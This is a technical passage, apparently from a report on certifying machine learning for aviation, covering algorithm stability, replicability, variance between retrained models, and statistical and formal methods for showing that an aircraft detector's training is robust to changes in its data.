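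The most promising results come from computing a bound for one training run instead of deriving a formula for all runs. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that formulas give vacuous bounds even for small networks, and that their computed bounds are orders of magnitude tighter. They tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, and final layers trained on top of large, fixed networks. The bounds loosen as the network gets deeper or trains for longer.

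Their main result also limits only the average gap over all the training sets the developer might have drawn. They sketch a much weaker version for the one training set actually used. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, it multiplies the computed stability by about 304, so guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require a stability of about 0.0003. In that version the stability has to hold between any two training sets, even if they have no examples in common, so an algorithm that met the requirement would hardly learn anything.

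None of these results gives a stability bound tight enough to present to an assessor for a detector trained in the ordinary way on a hundred thousand photographs. An applicant who trains only a small final layer on a fixed network is in a better position, because that layer can have a convex loss and a penalty. The theorem then covers the training of that layer but not the supplier's training of the rest of the network. Even using bounds only to rank candidate models can mislead. The MLEAP Consortium lists as a common pitfall that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so the candidate with the better score may generalise worse.

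### The same model from fresh data

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, ask for something much stronger. They draw two completely separate training sets from the same source, run the algorithm on both with the same random choices r, and require the identical model:

P[A(S, r) = A(S′, r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

They called this property reproducibility and have since switched to "replicability", which also avoids confusion with reproducible training in EASA's sense.

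An algorithm can usually give the same result on two different sets of photographs if it rounds its output. Suppose it estimates what share of photographs contain an aircraft, and the true share is 20%. Two samples of 10,000 photographs will typically give estimates about 0.0045 apart. The algorithm rounds each estimate to a grid with a spacing of 0.05, using the same randomly chosen starting point for both runs. The rounded estimates differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the original two, which happens about 9% of the time. With a fixed grid, they would differ about half the time if the true share happened to lie on a boundary. A random starting point makes every true share equally likely to fall near a boundary.

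Reducing the 9% to 0.9% with the same grid takes a hundred times as many photographs. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that the amount of data for such estimates must grow with 1/ρ². For learning a linear classifier, the amount of data in their guarantee grows much faster as the task gets harder. If a margin of 0.1 separates the classes, the margin alone contributes a factor of about 280 million.

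The shared random choices matter just as much. In *Replicability and stability in learning*, Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) showed that a replicable algorithm must be random, apart from trivial cases. They also showed that for many tasks, no algorithm can produce the same output with probability close to 1 without a shared seed. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out that sharing the random choices is easy in practice, because developers only have to publish the seed. But fixing the seed of an ordinary network does not make its training replicable, because the algorithm must also include the rounding.

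A replicable algorithm generalises because a fresh training set would almost certainly have led to the same model. The model therefore hardly depends on the particular photographs in S, so S can serve as a test set.

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement that the two models be identical. In one version, they must agree, with high probability, on any single input chosen beforehand. In another, they may disagree on at most a small share γ of inputs. The algorithms can use any ordinary learner as a component, but they need an enormous amount of data. The algorithm that achieves the single-input guarantee with a finite seed needs a number of examples that grows as d/(ρ⁴α⁷), where d is the VC dimension and α is the accuracy the learner gives up. With ρ = α = 0.1, that is 100 billion times d, before constants and logarithms.

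### Differential privacy, and the closest match to LM-11

Differential privacy came from a different concern, that a trained model might reveal whose records were in its training set. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets that differ in one example and any set E of possible models,

P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ E]

In differential privacy, the random choices protect the record, so they must stay secret, whereas replicability depends on sharing them. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy describe uniform stability as a deterministic version of differential privacy. Feldman and Vondrak note that, for losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the average loss of an ε-private predictor by at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 when ε = 0.1. Guaranteeing a stability of 1/n with 10,000 examples would require ε of about 0.0001. Conversely, developers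 can often make a uniformly stable algorithm private by adding noise to its output.

Privacy keeps the probabilities of the possible models nearly the same, but it doesn't guarantee that two actual models resemble each other, which is what certification needs. The earlier coin-tossing algorithm is perfectly private, yet two of its runs can disagree on every input.

| Property | What changes in the data | What must stay close | Random choices |
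|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | One example, in any training set | The loss on every input | None, fixed, or averaged out |
| Hypothesis stability | One example, in a typical training set | The loss on a typical input | None in the original definition |
| Replicability | All examples, drawn again from the same source | The entire model, which must be identical | Shared |
| Approximate replicability | All examples, drawn again from the same source | The answers on most inputs | Shared |
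| Differential privacy | One example, in any training set | The probability of each possible model | Secret and fresh |

Of the three main properties, uniform stability comes closest to what EASA asks for in LM-11. It deals with small changes to the data, covers wrong labels because the replacement may be any example, and allows a tolerance. Replicability requires an identical result after a far larger change to the data. It also assumes that both training sets come from the same source, so it does not protect against a labelling team that starts making a new kind of mistake.

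Uniform stability fits algorithm robustness even better if the developer applies it to the model's scores instead of the loss, as Bousquet and Elisseeff do for classifiers. It then requires that removing one example change no score, on any input, by more than β. This is the inequality for algorithm robustness with the strictest measure of distance. If β were 0.0001, replacing 300 photographs could change a score by at most 0.06, and an assessor would know what the applicant took EASA's "a lot" to mean. Slight noise in every photograph is still a problem, as it is for any definition that counts changed examples.

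A support vector machine with λ = 0.5 and 10,000 training examples provably satisfies this requirement. The requirement is just as sensible for a deep network, but its developer has no formula for β. The developer can instead compute a bound for the particular training run, or retrain the network and measure the stability.

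## How much retrained models differ in practice

When developers retrain a network, the new model usually scores almost exactly as well as the old one but gives different answers on some inputs. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and call a group of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Prediction churn is the share of answers that change when engineers replace a model in service.

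*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several ways to measure the differences at a single input. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that give different answers. If 49 of 50 detectors report an aircraft, 49 of the 1,225 pairs disagree, or 4%. Discrepancy compares every model with one reference model, which suits a developer who already has a detector in service. In the same example, discrepancy is close to zero if the reference is one of the 49, and close to 100% if it is the detector that doesn't report an aircraft. A third measure, local discrepancy, also perturbs the input slightly before running the other models on it. It mixes algorithm robustness with model robustness, so the developer can't tell from a high value which of the two is poor.

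### New seeds, same data

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and changed only the seed. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Most of this spread was chance variation on these particular test images. When Jordan split the images into two halves, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points with unlimited test images.

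The individual answers varied much more. After a longer training run of 128 passes through the data, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images, which is close to their error rate. Other researchers had already noticed this match between disagreement and error, and Jordan gives a short proof that assumes calibration. Suppose 80% of retrained detectors report an aircraft in each of a group of images. Calibration means that 80% of those images do contain one. A randomly chosen detector is then wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 for false alarms plus 0.2 × 0.8 for misses). The chance that two randomly chosen detectors disagree on an image is also 32%.

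Two retrained classifiers that are calibrated and have 5% error disagree on 5% of inputs, halfway between the possible extremes of 0 and 10%. For yes-or-no answers, this means they share about half their mistakes. Calibration fails when all the retrained models make the same mistake, because they then agree on a wrong answer.

The share of inputs on which retrained models disagree varies widely between tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image type and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. For one design trained on about 12,000 images of blood cells, the 50 networks did not all give the same answer on 1.2% of the test images. For another, trained on 546 breast ultrasound images, this happened on 50%. An image counts even if only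 one network differs, so these shares are not the rate at which two networks disagree, and training more networks can raise these shares but not lower them.

Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that the choice among the 50 networks is arbitrary, because in all but one of the combinations the accuracies were too close to tell any network apart from the best one. Their test is cautious, and a more sensitive one, which compares two networks image by image, could distinguish 88% of one group of CT-scan networks from the best. But the best network on a given test set ranks first partly by luck, which makes differences from it easier to find.

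Their results are also relevant to EASA's link between model complexity and reproducible training. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a related one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, the larger network was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of stable images rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points, respectively. On the other three image types, accuracy and the share of stable images changed by less than a point. Adding parameters to networks that already had far more parameters than examples therefore did not make retraining noticeably less reproducible, and it improved reproducibility where it raised accuracy.

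Models that score equally on ordinary test images may perform differently on unusual ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently once deployed. To detect underspecification, they retrained models with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new seed, and then stress-tested them, for example on noisy images or on separate groups of patients. They found differences between the retrained models in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

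They distinguish this from a fault in the training data that will affect every retrained model. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining with a new seed would not reveal that fault, because the new model would learn the same shortcut.

Jordan's measurements confirm the main claim for one kind of stress test. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The variation on sketches was more than seven times as large, though still small. This suggests checking retrained versions of the aircraft detector for differences first in conditions that the training photographs hardly cover, such as low sun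 with haze.

Results can vary much more with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small data set. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on 3,668 pairs of sentences. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the spread between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote for a finite test set. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

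### Certified robustness across ten seeds

The experiments above compared retrained models' answers or scores. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, instead tested whether retrained models are equally robust to changes in their input. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each with a different seed. They then ran a verifier on each network for the first 100 test images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to ε. A network's certified robustness is the share of the 100 images for which the verifier completed the proof within five minutes.

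They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The last column of the table shows how strongly a network's result on the first 50 images correlates with its result on the other 50.

| Images | ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
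| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

For comparison, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100 have a standard deviation of 28.9. The same ten digit networks had a mean accuracy of 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At that accuracy, two typical networks can disagree on at most about 1.1% of the test digits, since at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. A developer who measured only the disagreement rate would call this learning algorithm very robust, even though some of its networks pass a robustness requirement on most images and others fail it on most.

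Accuracy does not reflect the spread because it depends only on how a network classifies the unaltered image. Certification also depends on how far the image lies from the nearest point at which the classification changes. Two networks can both recognise a 7, one by a much wider margin than the other. Le and Cao also stopped each training run when the network reached 99.4% accuracy on the test set, so that the networks would be comparable. This narrowed the spread in accuracy, so the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 is partly a result of the design.

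The underlying margins vary less than the percentages do. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the mean share of certified images falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If the change that a typical image tolerates differs between seeds by about 0.001, roughly a seventh of 0.007, that is enough to produce a standard deviation near 29 points. Nearly all the networks might pass if the sensor's noise were well below 0.006, but for a developer with a fixed requirement of 0.007, whether the network passes depends on the seed. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, since an image counts as uncertified when the proof takes too long, even if the network is robust there.

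Le and Cao take the weak correlation for Mars frost as a warning that a seed with good results on one set of images may not do well on another. The correlation also suggests that much of the spread for frost came from chance in which images were tested. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for test length, real differences between the networks account for about 47% of the variance at ε = 0.0006 and have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Their share of the variance is about 85% at ε = 0.0009, and around 99% for the digits. Ten networks are too few for precise figures, but the difference between the two data sets is large.

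Le and Cao advise against choosing the seed with the highest certified robustness, partly because this tunes the seed on the test images. But the choice would have worked for the digits, because the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. A developer can check this by choosing a network on one set of images and verifying it on another. The proofs remain valid however the developer chose the network.

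Le and Cao also compare their standard deviations with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which is 9.85 points. This comparison is weaker because those papers train networks specifically to be certifiable, while Le and Cao used ordinary training, and the spreads may differ between the two methods. The 11.8 points for Mars frost is also the highest of six values, and the other five are between 4.9 and 6.3.

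The digits are the important case for certification because model robustness varies from one training run to the next. A successful verification of the old detector is therefore poor evidence about a retrained one, even if the two give the same answers on almost every test image.

### Changed training data

Jordan's experiments suggest that replacing a few photographs can change a model considerably over a long training run, even if the developer keeps the same seed. Jordan started two networks from the same seed but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, almost as much as networks with different seeds. Changing only the first batch of training images had a similar effect. Jordan did not try replacing a single photograph, but the result would probably be much the same if the photograph appeared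 early in training.

The inequality for algorithm robustness keeps the random choices fixed on both sides of the comparison, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the data in such networks, because any small change alters the trained model nearly as much as a new seed would. Hardt and colleagues found that after one example was replaced, the distance between the two sets of weights grew more slowly than the number of steps. The two results are compatible, since a slow drift over 12,800 steps, the length of Jordan's run, can still change 5% of the answers.

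*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) supports the same conclusion for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. With only five models per setting, these figures are rough.

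For linear models, developers can find the effect of changed labels without retraining by using the dataset multiplicity method that Meyer and colleagues illustrated with salaries. The developer describes the plausible training sets by specifying how many labels may be wrong, how far off each may be, and which examples may have errors. For a spam filter, the developer might specify that up to 2% of the labels may be wrong, anywhere in the data.

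In linear regression, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the worst case is easy to find. In the earlier ridge example without a penalty, the weights for the prediction at x = 3 are 3/14, 6/14 and 9/14. If one label may be off by 1, the prediction of 3 can move by at most 9/14, or 0.64. If two labels may each be off by 1, it can move by at most 15/14, or 1.07, which happens when the errors are in the two labels with the largest weights and have the same sign. If those two errors have opposite signs, the prediction moves by only 0.21. The method gives the worst case of 1.07, but a developer who retrained on random label errors would often see much smaller changes.

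Meyer and colleagues found that label errors they considered reasonable could change the predictions for many test examples in real data sets. They describe determining exactly which predictions could change as impractical even for decision trees, but their method can be applied to the last layer of a neural network if the developer keeps the other layers fixed.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, made much larger changes to the data. For each of nine data sets from chemistry, they trained ten small networks on bootstrap samples, which on average omit about 37% of the examples, and compared all 45 pairs. Four of the nine show the range:

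| Task | Training examples | Mean error rate | Average difference in accuracy | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from blood to brain | 1,300 | 13.3% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| Mutation-causing chemicals | 4,658 | 22.1% | 1.6 points | 15.2% |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE | 968 | 22.1% | 1.8 points | 16.1% |
| Heat resistance of porous materials | 1,251 | 28.2% | 1.5 points | 21.8% |

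The share of changed answers was 3 to 14 times the difference in accuracy. It rose with the error rate, as expected from Jordan's argument, but was only 52% to 77% of the error rate across the nine tasks, so the retrained models shared more than half their mistakes. A developer who used the share of changed answers to estimate the error rate would have underestimated it on every task.

More training data reduced the disagreement between retrained models only slightly. When Prastalo and Jablonka varied the number of BACE training molecules, 18.2% of the answers differed with 200 molecules, 15.0% with 600 and 16.1% with all 968. In a task where 30% of the molecules were positive, 25.1% of the answers for positive molecules differed, compared with 8.2% for negative ones. Similarly, if most camera images contain no aircraft, the disagreement rate on images with aircraft could be much higher than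 the overall rate.

### Other hardware and software

Changing machines alters only how sums are rounded, but in a network as sensitive as Jordan's that is enough to change the trained model. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image network 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different seeds, all on one type of graphics processor. The standard deviation in accuracy with the same seeds was 74% of that with different seeds, though with 50 runs in each group the true ratio could be anywhere from about 56% to 98%. They conclude that the processor contributes more to the variation than the seeds do. This treats the two contributions as separate, but Jordan's results suggest that either source alone can produce nearly the full spread.

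*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 small networks trained on the same machine from identical starting weights. No two ended with the same weights, but that alone does not show that the networks gave different answers.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got three different models from three types of graphics processor, even though the software, seed and deterministic settings were the same. To prevent this, they computed with extra digits and rounded after each operation. Where two machines might round in opposite directions, the first recorded its rounding direction and the second used the same one. This produced identical models on all three types of processor, for both a 23-million-parameter image network and a 117-million-parameter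 language model.

An assessor could use this method to check exact repeatability on her own hardware, but it would not make the algorithm more robust to a changed photograph.

Hardware may have larger effects. *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021) compared four CPUs and eight GPUs for training a network to predict the next frame of a video, with the same starting weights each time. The network learned quickly on the GPUs but not on the CPUs. The paper does not identify a mechanism, so a software difference may have been responsible.

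### When retrained models agree closely

Training on a convex loss with a penalty leads every run to the same minimum. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 0.01 points. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but longer training and data augmentation make their results more consistent. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points after four passes through the training data and 0.033 after 64. Augmentation adds randomly shifted, mirrored or partly masked copies of the training images. Networks trained without it had 3.5 times the variance in accuracy of networks that reached the same accuracy with augmentation but only a fifth of the data.

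A network with few outputs may also reach nearly the same result each time it is retrained. In *Eddeep* (2026), a network aligns distorted brain scans by estimating a small number of parameters for each whole image. Training with six different seeds produced validation losses that varied by only 0.44%, although one run needed 47 passes before it began to improve and most needed between 4 and 12. The comparison covers only the loss, and models with equal losses can still differ on individual scans.

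Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove a more general condition for models that predict numbers. It rests on an identity for the average squared difference D between two models:

D = 2 · (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 · error of their average)

Here "error" means mean squared error. If an aircraft is at pixel 100 and two detectors place it at 98 and 104, their squared errors are 4 and 16. The average of the two positions, 101, has a squared error of 1, so D = 2 · (4 + 16 − 2) = 36, which is the square of the 6-pixel distance between them. If averaging two models would hardly reduce the error, the models must already agree, whether or not they are accurate.

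The average of two networks of size n is a network of size 2n. If doubling the size would bring almost no improvement, two networks that are both close to the best possible for size n must give nearly the same predictions, even if they were trained on separate samples and have very different weights. This is a stronger reason to expect agreement than any of the stability bounds for deep networks, but the condition is demanding, because Eaton and colleagues assume a search over every network of that size, and ordinary gradient descent may find one much worse than the best. D is an average, like the disagreement rate, so it can be small even when two networks differ greatly on rare inputs.

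### Averaging several models

Averaging K models that vary independently divides the variance by K, so the typical difference between two such averages is √K times smaller than between two single models. The expected reduction is 29% for two models and 55% for five. On three tasks with numerical answers, Prastalo and Jablonka measured reductions of 29–32% with two networks and 55–58% with five. On the nine yes-or-no tasks, averaging five networks reduced the share of changed answers by 40–54%.

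These averages combined networks that were each trained on a different bootstrap sample, a method called bagging. When all five networks were trained on the same sample and differed only in their seeds, averaging changed the share of altered answers by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine tasks. Averaging over seeds removes only the variation due to seeds, and with a few hundred or a few thousand molecules, most of the variation came from the data.

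Bagging probably helps a developer who collects new data less than these figures suggest. Prastalo and Jablonka drew all the bootstrap samples from the same pool of molecules. With enough networks, two bagged averages from one pool would become identical, whatever the pool contained. A new pool would shift all the networks in an average together, and averaging can't remove a shift they share.

Eaton and colleagues also use averaging to guarantee agreement between retrained models. In stacking, a developer trains k models separately and fits the best weighted sum of their outputs. If two developers do this independently, the expected squared difference between their stacks' predictions is at most four times the drop in error from k models to 2k. For example, if ten models give a mean squared error of 5.0 pixels squared and twenty give 4.9, the expected squared difference between two stacks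 of ten is at most 0.4 pixels squared, which is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.6 pixels. The developer can estimate the drop in error on held-out images, which makes this one of the few guarantees in the field that are easy to check.

Models can also be allowed to abstain. Lockfisch and colleagues combined two, five or ten networks and accepted an answer only if all of them gave it. For most combinations of image type and network design, two such groups agreed more often than two single networks, and the accepted answers were more often correct. On breast ultrasound, however, two of the designs became less stable in larger groups. The groups also left some images without an answer, and on chest X-rays they agreed on a number of wrong answers.

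Developers can also train models to agree. Prastalo and Jablonka trained two networks together on different bootstrap samples, with a penalty whenever their predictions diverged. This reduced the number of changed answers by a median of 65% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The penalty's strength matters, as it did in ridge regression. The penalty strength that worked on molecules lowered accuracy by 26 points on a pretrained image network, while a much weaker penalty preserved that network's accuracy and still reduced the changes.

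Averaging does not reduce model robustness if the output is a number. If noise moves each detector's reported position by at most 2 pixels, it moves the average by at most 2 pixels. The drawback is that the aircraft has to carry and run all the networks. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose reconciling the models by correcting mislabelled outliers, fixing local biases and adjusting pairs of models that disagree, then training a single model to imitate the result. The aircraft would then run only one model, but the developer would have to measure the reproducibility of the extra round of training.

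## How to show that a learning algorithm is stable

An applicant who cannot calculate a useful stability bound for LM-11 can retrain the detector many times and measure how much the results differ. This works with any learning algorithm but samples only some of the possible changes to the training data. For some kinds of model, a program can instead compute limits that hold for every permitted change, though so far mostly for small models or small parts of large ones.

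### Planning a retraining test

The developer starts by deciding which changes to the training data could plausibly have happened. For the aircraft detector, the developer might replace 300 of the 100,000 photographs with others from a reserve, add as much noise as the camera produces, alter some labels and use a new random seed. To find a realistic rate of wrong labels, two people can label the same 1,000 photographs independently, and a third can settle the differences. Labellers probably miss gliders against cloud more often than airliners against a blue sky, so the developer should put most of the wrong labels on difficult photographs.

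The changes worth testing depend on the system. Belkacem and colleagues describe a speech-to-text system for air traffic control that must handle several accents, including French and Chinese. A developer could retrain it without some of the speakers with each accent. They also describe networks for the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which must reproduce complete lookup tables. A complete table leaves no other sample to collect, so new random seeds matter more there than replaced examples.

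To compare the detectors, the developer also needs images from every part of the ODD, including rare conditions such as low sun with haze. With 300 images per condition, two detectors with a true disagreement rate of 2% would typically disagree on 2 to 11 images, so several thousand unlabelled images per condition would give a more precise estimate. The developer should keep the test set out of this comparison so that it remains usable.

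Before the first run, the developer sets a limit, for example that a retrained detector may disagree with the delivered one on at most 2% of images in any weather. The limit has to be realistic, because the rate at which retrained classifiers disagree with each other is often close to their error rate. A single network with a 5% error rate will therefore rarely meet a limit of 1%.

Each retraining has to repeat the whole learning algorithm. If the developer chose the delivered detector from 20 candidates, each retraining needs 20 candidates too, so 59 retrainings take 1,180 training runs. A separate group of retrainings should change only the seed, so that the developer can tell how much of the variation between detectors comes from the data.

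The developer then compares each retrained detector with the delivered one and counts how many differ from it by more than the limit. Comparing the retrained detectors with each other adds little evidence, because the pairs overlap. For example, 59 detectors form 1,711 pairs, but a single odd detector appears in 58 of them.

### How many retrainings are enough

Suppose a share p of all possible retrainings would exceed the limit. The probability that none of N independent retrainings does so is (1 − p)^N. If p were 5%, the probability of seeing no breach in 59 retrainings would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A developer who sees none can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 5% of retrainings would exceed the limit. For any share ε and confidence 1 − β, the number needed is

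N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 1% and β = 5%, this gives 299.

| Retrainings without a breach | Largest share that could still exceed the limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The claim covers only retraining runs sampled in the same way as those in the test. For example, if the developer changed 1% of the labels at random, the result does not apply to errors from a labelling team that misses every helicopter, or to changes by an attacker who picks the most damaging labels.

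To pass reliably, an algorithm has to be much better than the claim suggests. Even if only 1% of retrainings exceed the limit, there is a 45% chance of at least one breach in 59 retrainings. The developer can plan for this by allowing one breach in 93 retrainings or two in 124, which supports the same claim, but has to choose the plan beforehand. Suppose a developer plans 59 retrainings, then adds 34 more after seeing one breach. If 5% of retrainings exceed the limit, this raises the chance of wrongly passing the algorithm from about 5% to 7.5%.

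The highest disagreement rate among the 59 retrainings is also worth reporting. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of retrainings would have a disagreement rate no higher than this. If the highest rate on haze images was 1.4%, reporting it gives an assessor more information than reporting only that the algorithm met a limit of 2%.

### Resampling the existing data

A developer without new photographs can build altered training sets from the existing ones, usually by the jackknife, k-fold resampling or the bootstrap.

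| Method | Photographs in each training set | Photographs that any two sets share | Number of retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | 99,999 | 99,998 | Up to 100,000 |
| Ten-fold resampling | 90,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| Bootstrap | About 63,000 different ones, some repeated | About 40,000 | As many as the developer wants |

To see how the jackknife works, suppose a learning algorithm always predicts the average of its training labels, which are 2, 4 and 9. It predicts 5 from all three, and 6.5, 5.5 or 3 when the 2, the 4 or the 9 is left out. The squared distances of these three predictions from 5 are 2.25, 0.25 and 4, which average 2.17. Training sets that differ in one example are much more alike than freshly collected ones, so the jackknife multiplies this average by n − 1, which is 2 here. The result, 4.33, estimates how much the prediction would vary between fresh sets of three labels.

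That multiplication causes trouble for neural networks, because their results vary by chance from one training run to the next. With 100,000 photographs, the factor is 99,999. Suppose chance moves the reported position of an aircraft by about 1 pixel between runs, whichever photograph is left out. The jackknife would turn this into a standard deviation of about 316 pixels. The jackknife works well for algorithms such as ridge regression, which have no random variation and for which a formula gives each result without retraining.

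In k-fold resampling, the developer divides the photographs into k equal parts and trains k detectors, each with a different part left out. Every photograph is new to exactly one detector, so the same runs also give an estimate of the error rate. But ten detectors are too few to estimate how often rare breaches occur. Their training sets also depend on each other, because each part left out for one detector is used to train all the others, so the formula for N doesn't strictly apply.

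The bootstrap avoids this problem because the developer draws each sample separately. The developer has to set the validation photographs aside before drawing. Otherwise, copies of one photograph can end up in both the training and validation sets, and the validation score will be too good.

Photographs from the same flight are often nearly identical, which can make all three methods misleading. Suppose the 100,000 photographs come from 200 flights. A bootstrap sample omits 37% of the photographs but still contains scenes from every flight, so the retrained detectors will probably agree more than detectors trained on new flights would. If the developer resamples whole flights instead, each sample omits about 73 of the 200, which is closer to how the data would change in a new collection.

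### Dependence and cost

Bootstrap samples are independent only given the collection they are drawn from. If the developer draws 59 of them from one collection, trains a model on each with a new seed and finds no breaches, the result supports a claim about other samples from that collection, but not about photographs that another team might have taken, because all 59 training sets share the gaps in the original collection.

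A reserve of fresh photographs helps, but replacing 300 photographs in each of 59 retrainings uses up 17,700 if none appears twice. Dividing the original collection into 59 separate training sets would make the sets independent, but each would have only about 1,700 photographs, and the results would apply to a much worse detector. A less demanding check is to train two detectors on separate halves of the collection. They will probably disagree more than detectors trained on all 100,000 photographs would, so a low disagreement rate between them is some evidence that the algorithm is stable.

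Cost is the main obstacle for large models. If one training run costs $100,000, then 299 cost about $30 million. A developer may have to settle for ten, which are enough to estimate the typical disagreement roughly, but a quarter of all retrainings could still exceed the limit. Retraining a smaller version of the network is cheaper, but the stability of a small network is weak evidence that a large one is stable. Developers who buy a network and train only its last layers can afford many more runs.

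### MLEAP's verdict on the available methods

The MLEAP Consortium judged that statistical methods are suitable for assessing a learning algorithm's stability, but that empirical and formal methods are not. Statistical methods calculate a figure from many results, as the retraining test does. Empirical methods rely on trials and observation of the system at work. The verdict on empirical methods is hard to dispute, because flight trials of one detector don't show what another training run would have produced.

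Belkacem and colleagues describe MLEAP's robustness task as evaluating trained models to check that their performance stays stable when the input data are corrupted or naturally noisy. The project's use cases drew on trained models from Airbus or open sources. This work is closer to what an applicant needs for LM-12 than for LM-11.

Several groups have developed formal methods for proving algorithm robustness, at least for particular training sets and inputs.

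### Training a decision tree on all permitted data at once

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* presents a tool, Antidote, that works with counts instead of individual training sets. In the earlier example with 13 black and white numbers, the best split separates numbers up to 10 from larger ones, and it remains a best split whichever two numbers are missing. The lower group has seven white numbers and two black ones. If up to two are missing, at least five white numbers remain in a group of at most nine, so the share of white is at least 5/9. At most two black numbers remain in a group of at least seven, so the share of black is at most 2/7. White therefore has the larger share in every case, and the number 5 keeps its label.

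The limit of 5/9 is cautious because the tool calculates the limits for the two counts separately. Removing two white numbers also shrinks the group to seven, so the true minimum is 5/7. Calculating the limits separately is fast but can make the tool miss a proof. The tool also has to follow every split that could be best, so deeper trees and larger changes are harder to certify.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* reports results for trees with two levels of splits, trained on 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens. For 38 of 100 test images, the tool proved that removing any 64 or fewer training images would not change the answer. A proof covers about 10^174 possible training sets and took about 800 seconds on average. The tool found no proof for the other 62, but their answers may still be stable.

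### Interval bounds through each gradient step

Gradient steps determine the weights of a neural network, so counting examples is not enough. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, replace each weight with an interval that contains its value for every permitted training set. At the start the interval has zero width, because they assume the same starting weights in every case. Each training step then works as follows:

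1. From the weight intervals, and from intervals for the pixels if the images may change, the program calculates an interval for the network's output on each example in the batch.
2. From that output and the range of possible labels, it calculates an interval for the gradient of each weight.
3. It combines the gradients over the batch, assuming that up to n examples are altered. For each weight separately, it picks the n alterations that move the average gradient furthest.
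4. It updates the limits. The new lower limit is the old lower limit minus the step size times the highest gradient, and the new upper limit is the old upper limit minus the step size times the lowest gradient.

Fitting the line f(x) = wx illustrates this. The training examples are again (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and one label may be wrong by up to 1. The loss is half the squared error, so each example has the gradient x(wx − y). Training starts at w = 0 and uses all three examples in every step. With a step size of 3/28, each step with correct labels halves the distance between w and its final value of 1.

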